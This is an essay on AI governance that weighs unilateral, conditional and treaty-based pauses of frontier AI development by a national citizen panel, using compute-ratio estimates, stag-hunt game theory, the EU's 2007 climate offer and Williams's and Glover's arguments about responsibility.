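The leader stays in front if its stop is shorter than its lead, whatever the follower does. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, makes this point about a slowdown of around a month, which American companies could begin without waiting for an international agreement. If the stop is much longer than the lead, the leader loses its place unless the follower also slows down a great deal. The follower's response matters most for stops between these lengths, such as a year, which can end with either country ahead.

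How much time the world gains also depends on the follower. The leader's 12-month stop delays the most advanced AI anywhere by 7 months if the follower keeps going at full speed, by 9.5 months if the follower slows once it catches up, and by the full 12 months if it slows immediately. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI might accept any of these results, but someone who mainly fears Chinese leadership would accept only the last.

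The leakage rate depends on whether it is measured in progress or in training compute. If the leading country stops for a year and a follower drops to half speed, the leader loses 12 months of progress and the follower loses 6, so leakage measured in progress is −50%. But the follower may have used as many chips and engineers as before and got less out of them. Leakage measured in training compute would then be zero, and a regulator who watched only foreign data centres would miss the slowdown.

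### Parrack's argument from computing power

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is its compute, about nine times China's, and that its lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. American companies can use some of that compute for things other than research and return it to research if they need to. Other estimates of the compute ratio are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives America 77% of compute capacity and China 12%, or about 6.4 to 1, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives about 10 to 1.

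More compute speeds up research because a company can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. The gain is less than proportional, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. These numbers fit a rule in which research speed grows with the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.87).

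The inverse of the estimate gives a rough value for r. A Chinese company with nobody to copy would work at 1/1.9, or about 53%, of the American company's speed, close to the half speed in the timing example. This ignores differences in staff, data and skill, and the real figure could be well above or below it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined. Under the square-root rule, Anthropic's research would be more than three times as fast as theirs. Yet Z.ai built a model as capable as GLM-5.2. Either copying makes up much of the difference, which supports the follower argument, or Chinese companies use their chips unusually well, which undermines it.

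Under Parrack's proposal, an American company would cap its research compute and continue to deploy its models. It could match a Chinese rival's research compute with less than a third of its own, or use twice as much as the rival, let its lead grow, and still have compute left for safety and security. Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not slow companies much, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. It would also give companies time to protect their models from spies. Without that protection, Parrack considers the American lead "functionally illusory".

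Deployment is the other half of the argument. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces, enough to field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker.

### Three ways the compute advantage could fail

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and America could not. If China has 1 unit and puts half into research, an American effort can match it with 0.5 of America's 9 units. That leaves 8.5 units for deployment against China's 0.5, which gives Parrack's ratio of 17 to 1. But this ratio assumes only one American effort. If five equal companies each matched the Chinese programme, they would use 2.5 units in total, or 28% of each company's compute, and the ratio would fall to 13 to 1. America could still do this comfortably. Pooling would matter more during a halt. If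 the American companies, with 1.8 units each, stopped work, a Chinese programme using the whole unit would move at about 75% of one such company's normal speed, by the square-root rule. A 7-month lead would then last a little over 9 months instead of 13.

The failure of export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China, is a more serious threat. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Astral Codex Ten, summarises that blog as arguing that these controls could make the difference between an American compute advantage of 30 to 1 and one of 1.7 to 1. If the national ratio fell from 9 to 1.7 and the ratio between individual companies fell in proportion, the American company would go from 3.5 times its rival's compute to about two thirds of it, and would be the slower of the two even without a cap. The controls are far from secure. Rhodium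 Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between enforcing them properly and treating them as something to bargain over with China. Pacing therefore depends on a policy that a citizen panel would not control.

America could also lose its lead by accident. Companies don't know exactly how far ahead they are, and a rival could make a breakthrough in secret. Spending twice as much on research as the rival gives a company some protection. Under the square-root rule, its research is about 1.4 times as fast, so it would tend to recover from small mistakes. A halted company, however, cannot respond until someone lifts the order. If the panel had to meet again first and took 17 weeks, the average for an assembly, a rival working at half speed would gain another two months.

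### How much survives a full stop

A cap on research can be very strict and still preserve the lead. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company cuts the share of its compute used to develop new capabilities from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. It keeps about 30% of its former research compute. With Parrack's 3.5-fold advantage, that is almost exactly what its Chinese counterpart would have if the counterpart still used 64% of its compute for research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway loop of AI improving AI by about a year. They think this alone would probably not prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

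A veto on training would give up the lead more quickly, but part of Parrack's argument would still apply. The companies would keep their chips, earn money from existing models and have time to improve security. Lifland and colleagues include a temporary halt to training among their proposals. Until rules that allow training to resume are ready, companies would spend all their compute on running models for outside customers and stop improving even their unreleased ones.

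Once the stop ended, the compute advantage would help the leader recover. The follower that slows to half speed on drawing level is 2.5 months ahead after a year. The restarted leader gains half a month on it every month, so it catches up in five months. This assumes that the leader has kept its staff and that being ahead gives the follower no extra speed. The second assumption is doubtful, because Parrack's estimate of 1.9 applies only when both sides have equally capable AI. If AI does most of the research, better models could more than make up for fewer chips, and the former leader might never catch up. Having nine times as many AI workers would also help the former leader less if the follower's AI workers could find software weaknesses that its own could not.

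The argument would mostly fail if the veto also covered deployment. The AI workforce would be gone, along with the revenue that pays for new chips. Idle chips also lose value, and their unused computing time can't be saved for later. Companies would have good reason to sell their hardware or move it abroad.

An American order in June 2026 shows how hard it is to sustain even a short stop to deployment. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such restrictions are hard to maintain while similar models are available elsewhere. The order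 was too brief to show whether foreign developers would slow down, and it restricted access to the models but did not restrict research.

### When followers don't slow down

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, argues that Chinese developers copy American models because it is cheap, not because they have to, as the follower argument assumes. Chinese experts could write the same training data, though with more money and effort. Distilled data also mostly prepares a model for later reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which produces the largest gains. If this is right, an end to new American models would raise Chinese developers' costs more than it slowed them down. But this kind of training takes a lot of compute, which Chinese companies lack, so higher costs would probably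 slow them somewhat.

Chinese companies also have their own plans. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the loop of AI improving AI "a very plain idea". An observer in China, quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, described national plans for data centres, chips and power, and quiet confidence that the country would get its training done even if it never fully caught up. These ambitions are weak evidence of ability, but they suggest that Chinese developers would try to continue alone.

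Followers might try harder as they got closer to the front. A company 7 months behind can save money by copying, but once it catches up it has nothing left to copy and a chance to lead the world. Investors and the Chinese government might then give it more money and chips, which would raise r when, according to the argument, it should fall. This is a reason to trust the last column of the table more than the one before it, and even the last column may be optimistic. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) rejects a unilateral slowdown on game-theoretic grounds. In a typical race game each side chooses its own speed, but the follower argument depends on one side being unable to choose. That may be true of a company that only copies, but it becomes less true as the company learns to do its own research.

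Theft could end the follower's dependence sooner. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) describes how the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts, and argues that a hostile state could easily do the same. Suppose that the follower drops to half speed at once but steals the leader's best unreleased model three months into the 12-month stop. It draws level immediately and, at half speed for the remaining nine months, finishes 4.5 months ahead instead of 1 month behind.

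Harjas argues against racing on the grounds that China may steal an automated researcher if a company builds it before being able to protect it. A stop would at least keep the most valuable model from existing, but it would not protect the models that companies have already trained. A panel that wanted the follower argument to hold would therefore have to let security work continue, and probably require it.

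### Why the argument fails outside the leading country

A panel in a country that does not lead can't use this argument, because stopping that country's developers would do little to slow anyone else. If a British panel stopped a British company 10 months behind the frontier, the company would be 22 months behind after a year, and Chinese developers could still learn from the latest American models. Britain's best claim to a leading developer is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but its American parent company could relocate the work to California.

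A smaller country could slow everyone if it controlled something that all developers needed. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and both America and China would be affected if it stopped exporting them. But a panel that could only veto Taiwan's own frontier AI work would have no power over chip exports. A Chinese panel could slow other countries slightly more than a British one could, since American companies use some Chinese techniques. Even so, if America's lead rests mainly on its own research and compute, a Chinese halt would slow America much less than an American halt would slow China.

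## The case for restraint that depends on what rivals do

A country that can't count on its rivals to slow down by themselves can make its own restraint conditional, beginning, continuing or ending it according to what other countries do. Supporters of conditional restraint share much of the worry about rivals, but think rivals might agree to slow down if each were confident that the others were doing the same.

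### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describe a race among AI companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use Chinese competition as their main argument against binding rules at home, so ending the international race would remove the best excuse for the race among companies.

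Landemore and Tang think the race to develop frontier AI is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, the game people often compare it to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by breaking an agreement whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a story of Rousseau's, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, so they go after a hare only when they expect someone else to leave. The stag stands for frontier AI that developers pace for long enough to make it safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country can take by racing on.

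If Landemore and Tang are right, nobody has to force the players to cooperate, but the players do need assurance, which requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, who could verify a company's pace. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so Landemore and Tang doubt that the evaluators' reports would reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. They propose a citizens' assembly as the witness, one that represents humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

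In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore describes a system in which local and national citizen assemblies would pass their results to a global one, probably convened by the United Nations, which would approve a constitution for AI. No court could enforce it, but countries that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research and preferential supplies of chips, along with some diplomatic credibility. Landemore compares the constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and concedes that many signatories of that declaration violate it daily.

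Ordinary citizens can't inspect a data centre, so a global assembly would have to rely on inspectors, and its findings would be about as reliable as theirs. It could add more when everyone agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether a country had broken a promise. A government might also find it harder to dismiss a body that included its own citizens, unless other countries suspected that the government had chosen or coached them.

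### How much trust pacing requires

A small example shows what assurance can do. The table gives one country's payoffs, and its rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country paces | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the country's confidence that its rival will pace. Pacing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is at least as good when

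4p ≥ 2 + p, so p ≥ 2/3.

A country that is 60% confident its rival will hold back will therefore race. If the rival reasons the same way, each gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both held back. A credible witness who raised both countries' confidence to 70% would change both decisions.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p at every level of confidence. Even a country that is certain its rival will pace prefers 5 to 4. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and a witness who only provides reassurance doesn't help.

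Besides reassuring each country, inspectors can change the payoffs if they catch cheating early. Suppose they detect it half the time, soon enough for the other country to resume racing at no disadvantage, so that both then get 2. Racing against a rival that paces is now worth 3.5 on average instead of 5, and pacing against a rival that races is worth 1 instead of 0. Pacing is again the better choice once confidence that the rival will pace exceeds two thirds. So even if Landemore and Tang are wrong about the game, fast and reliable inspection could turn it into the one they describe.

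The required trust also depends on a country's payoff from pacing alone. If that payoff rises from 0 to 1 in the original stag hunt, the threshold falls from two thirds to one half. If it rises to 2, perhaps because the country has enough spare compute to recover its lead, the country needs no trust. A country with a strong lead can therefore offer to pace on easier terms than one with a weak lead.

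Trust is harder with more players. In Rousseau's stag hunt, the hunt fails if even one hunter leaves. If a company has five rivals that decide independently, each must be about 92% likely to keep its word for there to be a two-thirds chance that all five do. This is a good reason for a government to set the same legal limit for all its companies before it negotiates with another government.

### What would show which game it is

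The stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma versions differ only in what a country gains by racing while its rival paces. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks people assert the value of a lead more than they demonstrate it. He asks which capabilities a lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics matter too. Evidence that leads fade quickly or are hard to use would point towards a stag hunt, and a demonstration that a few months' lead let one country disable another's defences would support the prisoner's dilemma.

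Beliefs about loss of control matter just as much. Suppose that racing alone is worth 6 if the AI stays under control and 0 if it doesn't. A government will then prefer racing alone to the 4 it gets from pacing together only if it puts the chance of losing control below one third. Washington and Beijing could therefore rank these options differently, and one government that prefers to race alone is enough to ruin the agreement.

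Leaders' public statements reveal little about which game they are playing. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes President Trump telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which sounds like a prisoner's dilemma. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed Amodei's call to slow down, which sounds like a stag hunt. But in both games every player does better when its rival slows down, so even a player that intends to race has reason to call for a slowdown. The game theorist Robert Aumann made the same point about promises in 1990.

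A country's actions are better evidence of its intentions than its statements. A country that can see its rival restraining AI development will do the same in a stag hunt and take advantage of it in a prisoner's dilemma. Accepting intrusive inspections also suggests that a country intends to cooperate, because a country that plans to cheat has more to lose from them. A refusal is harder to interpret, since an honest government might fear that inspectors would steal its companies' secrets.

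### The European Union's conditional offer

The European Union made a conditional offer of this kind in climate policy. In March 2007, its leaders promised to cut emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

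The EU never adopted the 30% target. In May 2010, after the Copenhagen climate summit ended without a binding treaty, the European Commission wrote that the conditions were "clearly not met". The offer contained no formula for what counted as comparable and named no outside judge, so the EU itself decided whether its condition had been met.

By then the recession had made emissions cuts cheaper. The Commission estimated that the 20% target would cost €48 billion a year by 2020 instead of the €70 billion it had expected, and that a 30% target would cost €81 billion, only €11 billion more than the EU had originally been prepared to pay. The British, French and German ministers responsible for climate policy argued that summer for moving to 30% without waiting. But the condition gave governments a reason to hold back, because they might still get commitments from other countries in exchange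 for the deeper cut. According to the European Environment Agency, emissions in 2020 were 31% below their 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic, so the EU reached the conditional target even though other countries had not met the condition.

The size of the offer probably also mattered. The additional ten percentage points came to about 1% of the world's emissions, which gave America and China little reason to change their energy policies. An American offer to pace frontier AI would be worth far more to China because American companies lead the field. A British panel, however, would be in a weaker position than the EU was. The unconditional 20% cut is probably the part most worth copying. A panel could impose a moderate limit at once and make only the complete stop depend on rivals, so some restraint would remain if negotiations failed.

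### A verdict to stop if rivals stop

The simplest conditional verdict for a national panel would order frontier work to stop as soon as certain rivals stop. The country would never stop alone, so it would never risk the worst payoff, but it might never stop at all. If a Chinese body reached the same verdict, each country would wait for the other unless they agreed on a common date to stop.

Someone also has to certify that the rival has stopped, and a panel is badly placed to do it. The evidence might include satellite images, intercepted messages and reports from informants, which intelligence agencies would not show to people without security clearance. Vetting the members would take time and exclude some of them, which would undermine the lottery. Members without clearance could read a declassified summary but couldn't check it against the evidence.

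Certification would therefore fall to ministers or intelligence agencies, and a government that wanted to keep racing could never certify. The panel could limit this power by deciding beforehand how confident officials must be and having a judge or a committee of security-cleared legislators apply that standard. This would fit the division of labour between citizens and specialists that Xiyue recommends.

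### A stop that lapses unless others match it

A panel could instead order an immediate stop that ends on a fixed date unless rivals match it. The rival then sees the restraint before it chooses. The stop therefore tests which game the countries are playing, and a leading country can stay ahead if the stop is shorter than its lead.

The same officials would have to certify whether the rival had matched the stop. If they couldn't tell, the stop would end, so uncertainty would favour racing, as it does under a verdict that takes effect only once rivals stop. A law could reverse this by keeping the stop in force until officials proved that the rival was still racing. But the rival could then hide its work and keep the other country stopped indefinitely.

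Members could rely mostly on public tests of released models to judge how long the stop should last, though unreleased models might make the real gap larger or smaller. They would be less able to judge the rival's reply. A second assembly could take up most of a six-month stop, so members would have to specify in their first verdict what counts as a matching response from the rival and what would justify an extension.

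A rival that knows the deadline for matching the stop can wait for it to pass, or announce a match just before it and resume work afterwards. Companies at home might also use the stop to prepare a huge training run for the day it ends, and so make up much of the lost time. The panel's verdict could prevent this by limiting how fast they may restart.

### Denying chips or market access

A group of countries could go further and penalise developers that do not face comparable oversight. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A new international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, by checking whether each state's rules met common standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop selling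 those jurisdictions inputs such as chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) made chips central, proposing that only states with certified regulation should be able to import advanced ones. Both proposals use border measures, like the EU's charges on some carbon-intensive imports.

Penalties change the payoffs rather than the level of trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone was worth 5. If exclusion takes 2 points from any country that races, racing alone is worth 3 and racing together is worth 0, so pacing is at least as good whatever the rival does, and no witness is necessary. However, the group must be able to punish every country that races, including its strongest member. If America led the group, it is hard to see who would cut off American companies.

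The threat also has less force against China, because America already restricts chip sales there. America could offer to restore access as a reward for joining, but Amodei wants to negotiate with China while "holding the line on export controls", which would rule out that reward. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an essay he published in June as a plan for democracies to wall themselves off through supply chains and export controls. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that governance of such large risks must extend beyond one alliance. It proposes giving a body with wider legitimacy the power to certify and restrict dangerous systems, and involving the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks in setting the standards.

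A national panel could decide what level of oversight counts as comparable. This design relies least on secret intelligence, because laws, inspection reports and records of chip sales can mostly be public, although intelligence agencies would still have to find hidden data centres. Restricting market access works poorly against open-weight models, because downloads don't pass through customs. Governments could also define "comparable" in ways that protect their own companies from competition.

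### Parallel panels in several countries

Several countries could put the same question to citizen panels at the same time and agree to stop if enough of the panels vote to. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed running a global assembly alongside local ones in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make community assemblies and global deliberation central to international AI governance.

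Parallel panels would show each country whether informed citizens elsewhere wanted to slow down, which is better evidence than a government's description of its own public. Inspectors would still have to certify that the governments then complied. Every panel could study the same public evidence, but no country would give its secrets to foreign panels. If each government added a secret briefing for its own panel, the panels would no longer be answering the same question.

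China is the hardest case, though ordinary residents have influenced official decisions there. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010) describes how the township of Zeguo let a random sample of residents deliberate in 2005 over which public works to build, and officials followed their priorities. But stopping a national AI programme is a much bigger decision than choosing local roads and parks. Foreigners would suspect that the government had steered a Chinese panel if it voted to continue, and would doubt that the government would obey if it voted to stop.

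### Plans and escape clauses from AI companies

The companies' own plans mix unconditional and conditional steps. Amodei's first step was unconditional. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, an idea he takes from bank supervision. Under his plan, developers in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify compliance. The steps need not happen in that order, and none halts training. He hopes to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

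Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. In November, Amodei put forward five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. A legislature that accepted this principle could ask a citizen panel to choose the limit and have evaluators check it.

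Later that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposed measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. This is a serious problem for any conditional agreement, because a developer could appear to stay within the limit while its models kept improving.

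Companies' safety policies already contain conditions about competitors, but these mostly excuse a company from restraint. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. According to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

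In all three cases, the company decides whether its own condition has been met. If every company may relax when a competitor does, one careless developer can lower the standard for the rest. A national law could stop companies from using domestic competitors as an excuse, but they could still use foreign ones.

### Treaties and Dean Ball's questions

The open letter from frontier AI employees, which *Civic Wave* (2026) quotes, asks for American support for international work on the technical and governance tools that pacing would require, a more modest request than a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further. They propose a coalition led by America and China that would limit the computation used for training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Because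 the members would not trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify their use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. The Toda Peace Institute suggests starting with a United Nations process on verification, designed to work between rivals that distrust each other.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, asks people who want a pause agreed between America and China what precise objective would allow it to end, who would decide that the countries had reached it, and what would happen if they disagreed. His questions are reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and strong public support for it, but doesn't specify a test or who would decide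 whether it had been met. A treaty could specify tests for each stage and a rule for disagreements. If both countries had to agree to end the pause, either could block the other's progress indefinitely. If it ended whenever one country was satisfied, the less cautious country would decide. National panels could measure public support, but they couldn't resolve a technical dispute between governments.

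Ball also asks whether America would need capital controls to keep investors from funding chip factories, data centres or AI companies in third countries, and whether it would have to revoke researchers' passports. American law already contains less drastic methods. Since January 2025, the Treasury has restricted investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum computing, without controlling capital in general. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China, even if they live abroad, which restricts their work rather than their travel. But these rules apply to a few countries that America considers a threat, and a pause might require similar restrictions on work in friendly ones.

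Ball next raises the problem that capital controls and travel bans are common in autocracies. One answer is that democracies also restrict investment and expertise in fields such as nuclear technology, under laws that courts and legislatures can review. This answer works best while dangerous AI needs huge data centres that few people can build. If better algorithms let a small group build it cheaply, the controls would have to cover far more people and would begin to resemble those Ball fears.

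An agreement to pause frontier AI development should probably eventually include every country that could host large data centres, since a pause between only two countries would encourage developers to move to others. It needn't start with all of them. America and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips and could make sales conditional on joining, provided that they also kept track of chips they had already exported.

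### Whether citizens want restraint to depend on other countries

In the five national US polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. None of the questions mentioned what other countries would do, so the polls provide little evidence about whether support for slowing down depends on what rivals do.

The wording of conditions seems to matter, though. In mid-September, CBS News and YouGov asked what American companies should do about the speed of AI research and development, and 12% chose to stop it. About a week later, Quinnipiac University offered the option to stop powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 30% chose that. The polls differed in other ways, so the condition may explain only part of the gap. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street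 Journal poll that also included a safety condition, in which 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place.

The closest evidence about rivals is a survey reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. This suggests many Americans don't share their leaders' priorities. But respondents did not have to choose between the two aims, and someone who rated human control highest might still reject a pause that China ignored.

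Research on climate policy has tested more directly whether people's support depends on what other countries do. Tingley and Tomz (2014), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in America and 25 other countries and found little support for making cuts in fossil fuel use conditional on other countries doing the same. Respondents were more supportive of economic sanctions against polluting countries, especially those that broke a treaty. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, found that people in France, Germany, Britain and America preferred agreements that more countries joined. The two findings are compatible, because people can want other countries to join without refusing to act until they do.

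If citizens thought about AI in the same way, a panel might prefer a limit backed by border measures to a verdict that waited for rivals. However, many people fear that a country that keeps developing AI could become able to defeat its neighbours, which is not a risk when a country keeps burning coal. A better survey would ask three randomly chosen groups about the same pause, telling one group that China had agreed to it, another that China had refused, and the third nothing about China. Surveying panel members this way before and after they heard the evidence would also show whether deliberation makes people more or less willing to act alone.

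## The case for a veto whatever rivals do

Some supporters of a national veto would want one even if every rival kept developing frontier AI and the world became no safer. They think a country is responsible for its own actions and should do its share even when others don't. They also think morality and law both forbid it from endangering foreigners who never agreed to the risk.

### George and the weapons laboratory

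In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known example of responsibility for one's own acts. George, a newly qualified chemist, is offered a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but his family is suffering because he can't find work. If he refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist who will take the research in a more dangerous direction.

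If George refuses the laboratory's only vacancy, the other chemist will fill it, so the leakage rate is 100%. The work is also riskier in the other chemist's hands, so George's refusal makes the world more dangerous by the break-even formula. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences would normally tell him to take the job.

Williams argued that this leaves out our special responsibility for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do. If George refuses, the weapons will result from the other chemist's aims and decisions, even though George could have prevented some of them. If he accepts, weapons research becomes his own work. Williams thought that people would lose their integrity, the unity between their convictions and their actions, if they had to drop their deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans changed which choice would have the best results.

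Williams accepted that consequences can sometimes decide what a person should do. In his companion example, an army captain is about to execute twenty prisoners but will release nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but he objected to a way of thinking that made the choice look easy.

### The consequentialist answer

"It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 paper by Jonathan Glover (Polish translation, Glover, 2003), examines George's kind of excuse, which people were then using to defend British arms sales to South Africa. Glover points out that it would also justify working as a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody else will always be willing to do the job. But he finds it very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

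Glover first deals with harms that seem too small to count. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, yet they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm. By the same reasoning, a country that does 2% of the world's frontier work can't treat its part of the risk as zero.

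This principle applies to harm that builds up incrementally. In an election, by contrast, a vote that doesn't change the winner has no effect on the result. Frontier AI may be more like an election if the main danger is that someone builds one particular kind of system. The principle also doesn't help if other countries would replace the whole 2%.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't solve the problem either. Fully described, George's act is taking a weapons job that someone equally able would otherwise take, and if everyone in his position did the same, the weapons would still exist. Leaving out what others would do changes the answer, but it can lead to disaster. In Glover's example, a state in a balance of terror reasons that all states should disarm, so it disarms alone and may be annihilated.

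Glover finds side effects more promising. If George refuses, he can look for more useful research. His refusal may make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and secretly worked as slowly as he dared, he would have to deceive people every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life. Small effects can also lead to larger ones, as when a few people sell a currency, confidence falls and more people sell.

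None of this guarantees that refusing is better. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects has little influence and a lot to lose. When side effects aren't enough to make refusing better, Glover thinks we should accept the excuse. On this view, as Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) puts it, an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong.

Glover rejects the alternative principle, which he names after Solzhenitsyn, that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. People who follow it avoid doing wrong themselves, but others probably suffer as a result. Glover recalls a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel tries to pull an old woman from a lake of fire with an onion, the only thing she ever gave away. When other sinners cling to her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers. It breaks, and she falls back in. Glover admires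 people who can't bring themselves to kill, but he thinks admiring someone's character is different from deciding what to do.

### From a person to a state

Williams's argument is hard to apply to a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he wanted moral theory to avoid "alienating individuals from their deepest values, cares and life-projects". A country has laws and policies but no life of its own for a project to shape. The legal philosopher Liam Murphy, in *International Responsibility for Global Environmental Harm*, finds it unclear how a state could have a "practical orientation". He also thinks that calling a group morally responsible matters only if we learn something from it about the responsibility of its members.

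A veto also differs from George's choice to turn down work himself, because it stops other people from working, including many engineers who don't share his objection. Most frontier developers are private companies, so a government that lets them continue permits the work rather than doing it. Williams's argument therefore fits an engineer who resigns, and perhaps a government that refuses to run its own frontier project. It fits a citizen panel less well, because the panel decides for millions of people who must live with the result.

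Glover's conclusion applies to states more easily, since he judges them by the effects of their actions, as he does people. A state's refusal could also have larger side effects than a person's. He says it would matter if someone like Bertrand Russell broke ranks, although most people attract far less attention. In this respect, America would be more like Russell, and a country with one minor developer would be more like the obscure scientist. A halt could also free engineers and chips for medicine or safety research.

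"Someone else will do it" is less certain for frontier AI than for a job with one vacancy. Developers in several countries can build frontier models at the same time, so one developer's work may add to the danger rather than replace another's. Suppose a veto would stop 100 units of work and 30 equally risky units would start abroad in response. The excuse then applies to only 30 of the 100 units. A country that wanted to continue would have to justify the other 70 by their benefits.

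### Fair shares when others do nothing

Many people feel that a country should do its part even if others don't. *Moral demands in nonideal theory* (Murphy, 2000) develops a view of this kind about the duty to help others. Murphy thinks that when some people fail to do their part, it is unfair to demand a bigger sacrifice from those who do theirs.

His limit on sacrifice could count against a veto as well as for it. In the stag hunt, a country loses much more from the same restraint when its rival races. If fairness limits how much a country must sacrifice, one that ought to stop when everyone else stops may have no duty to stop when nobody else does.

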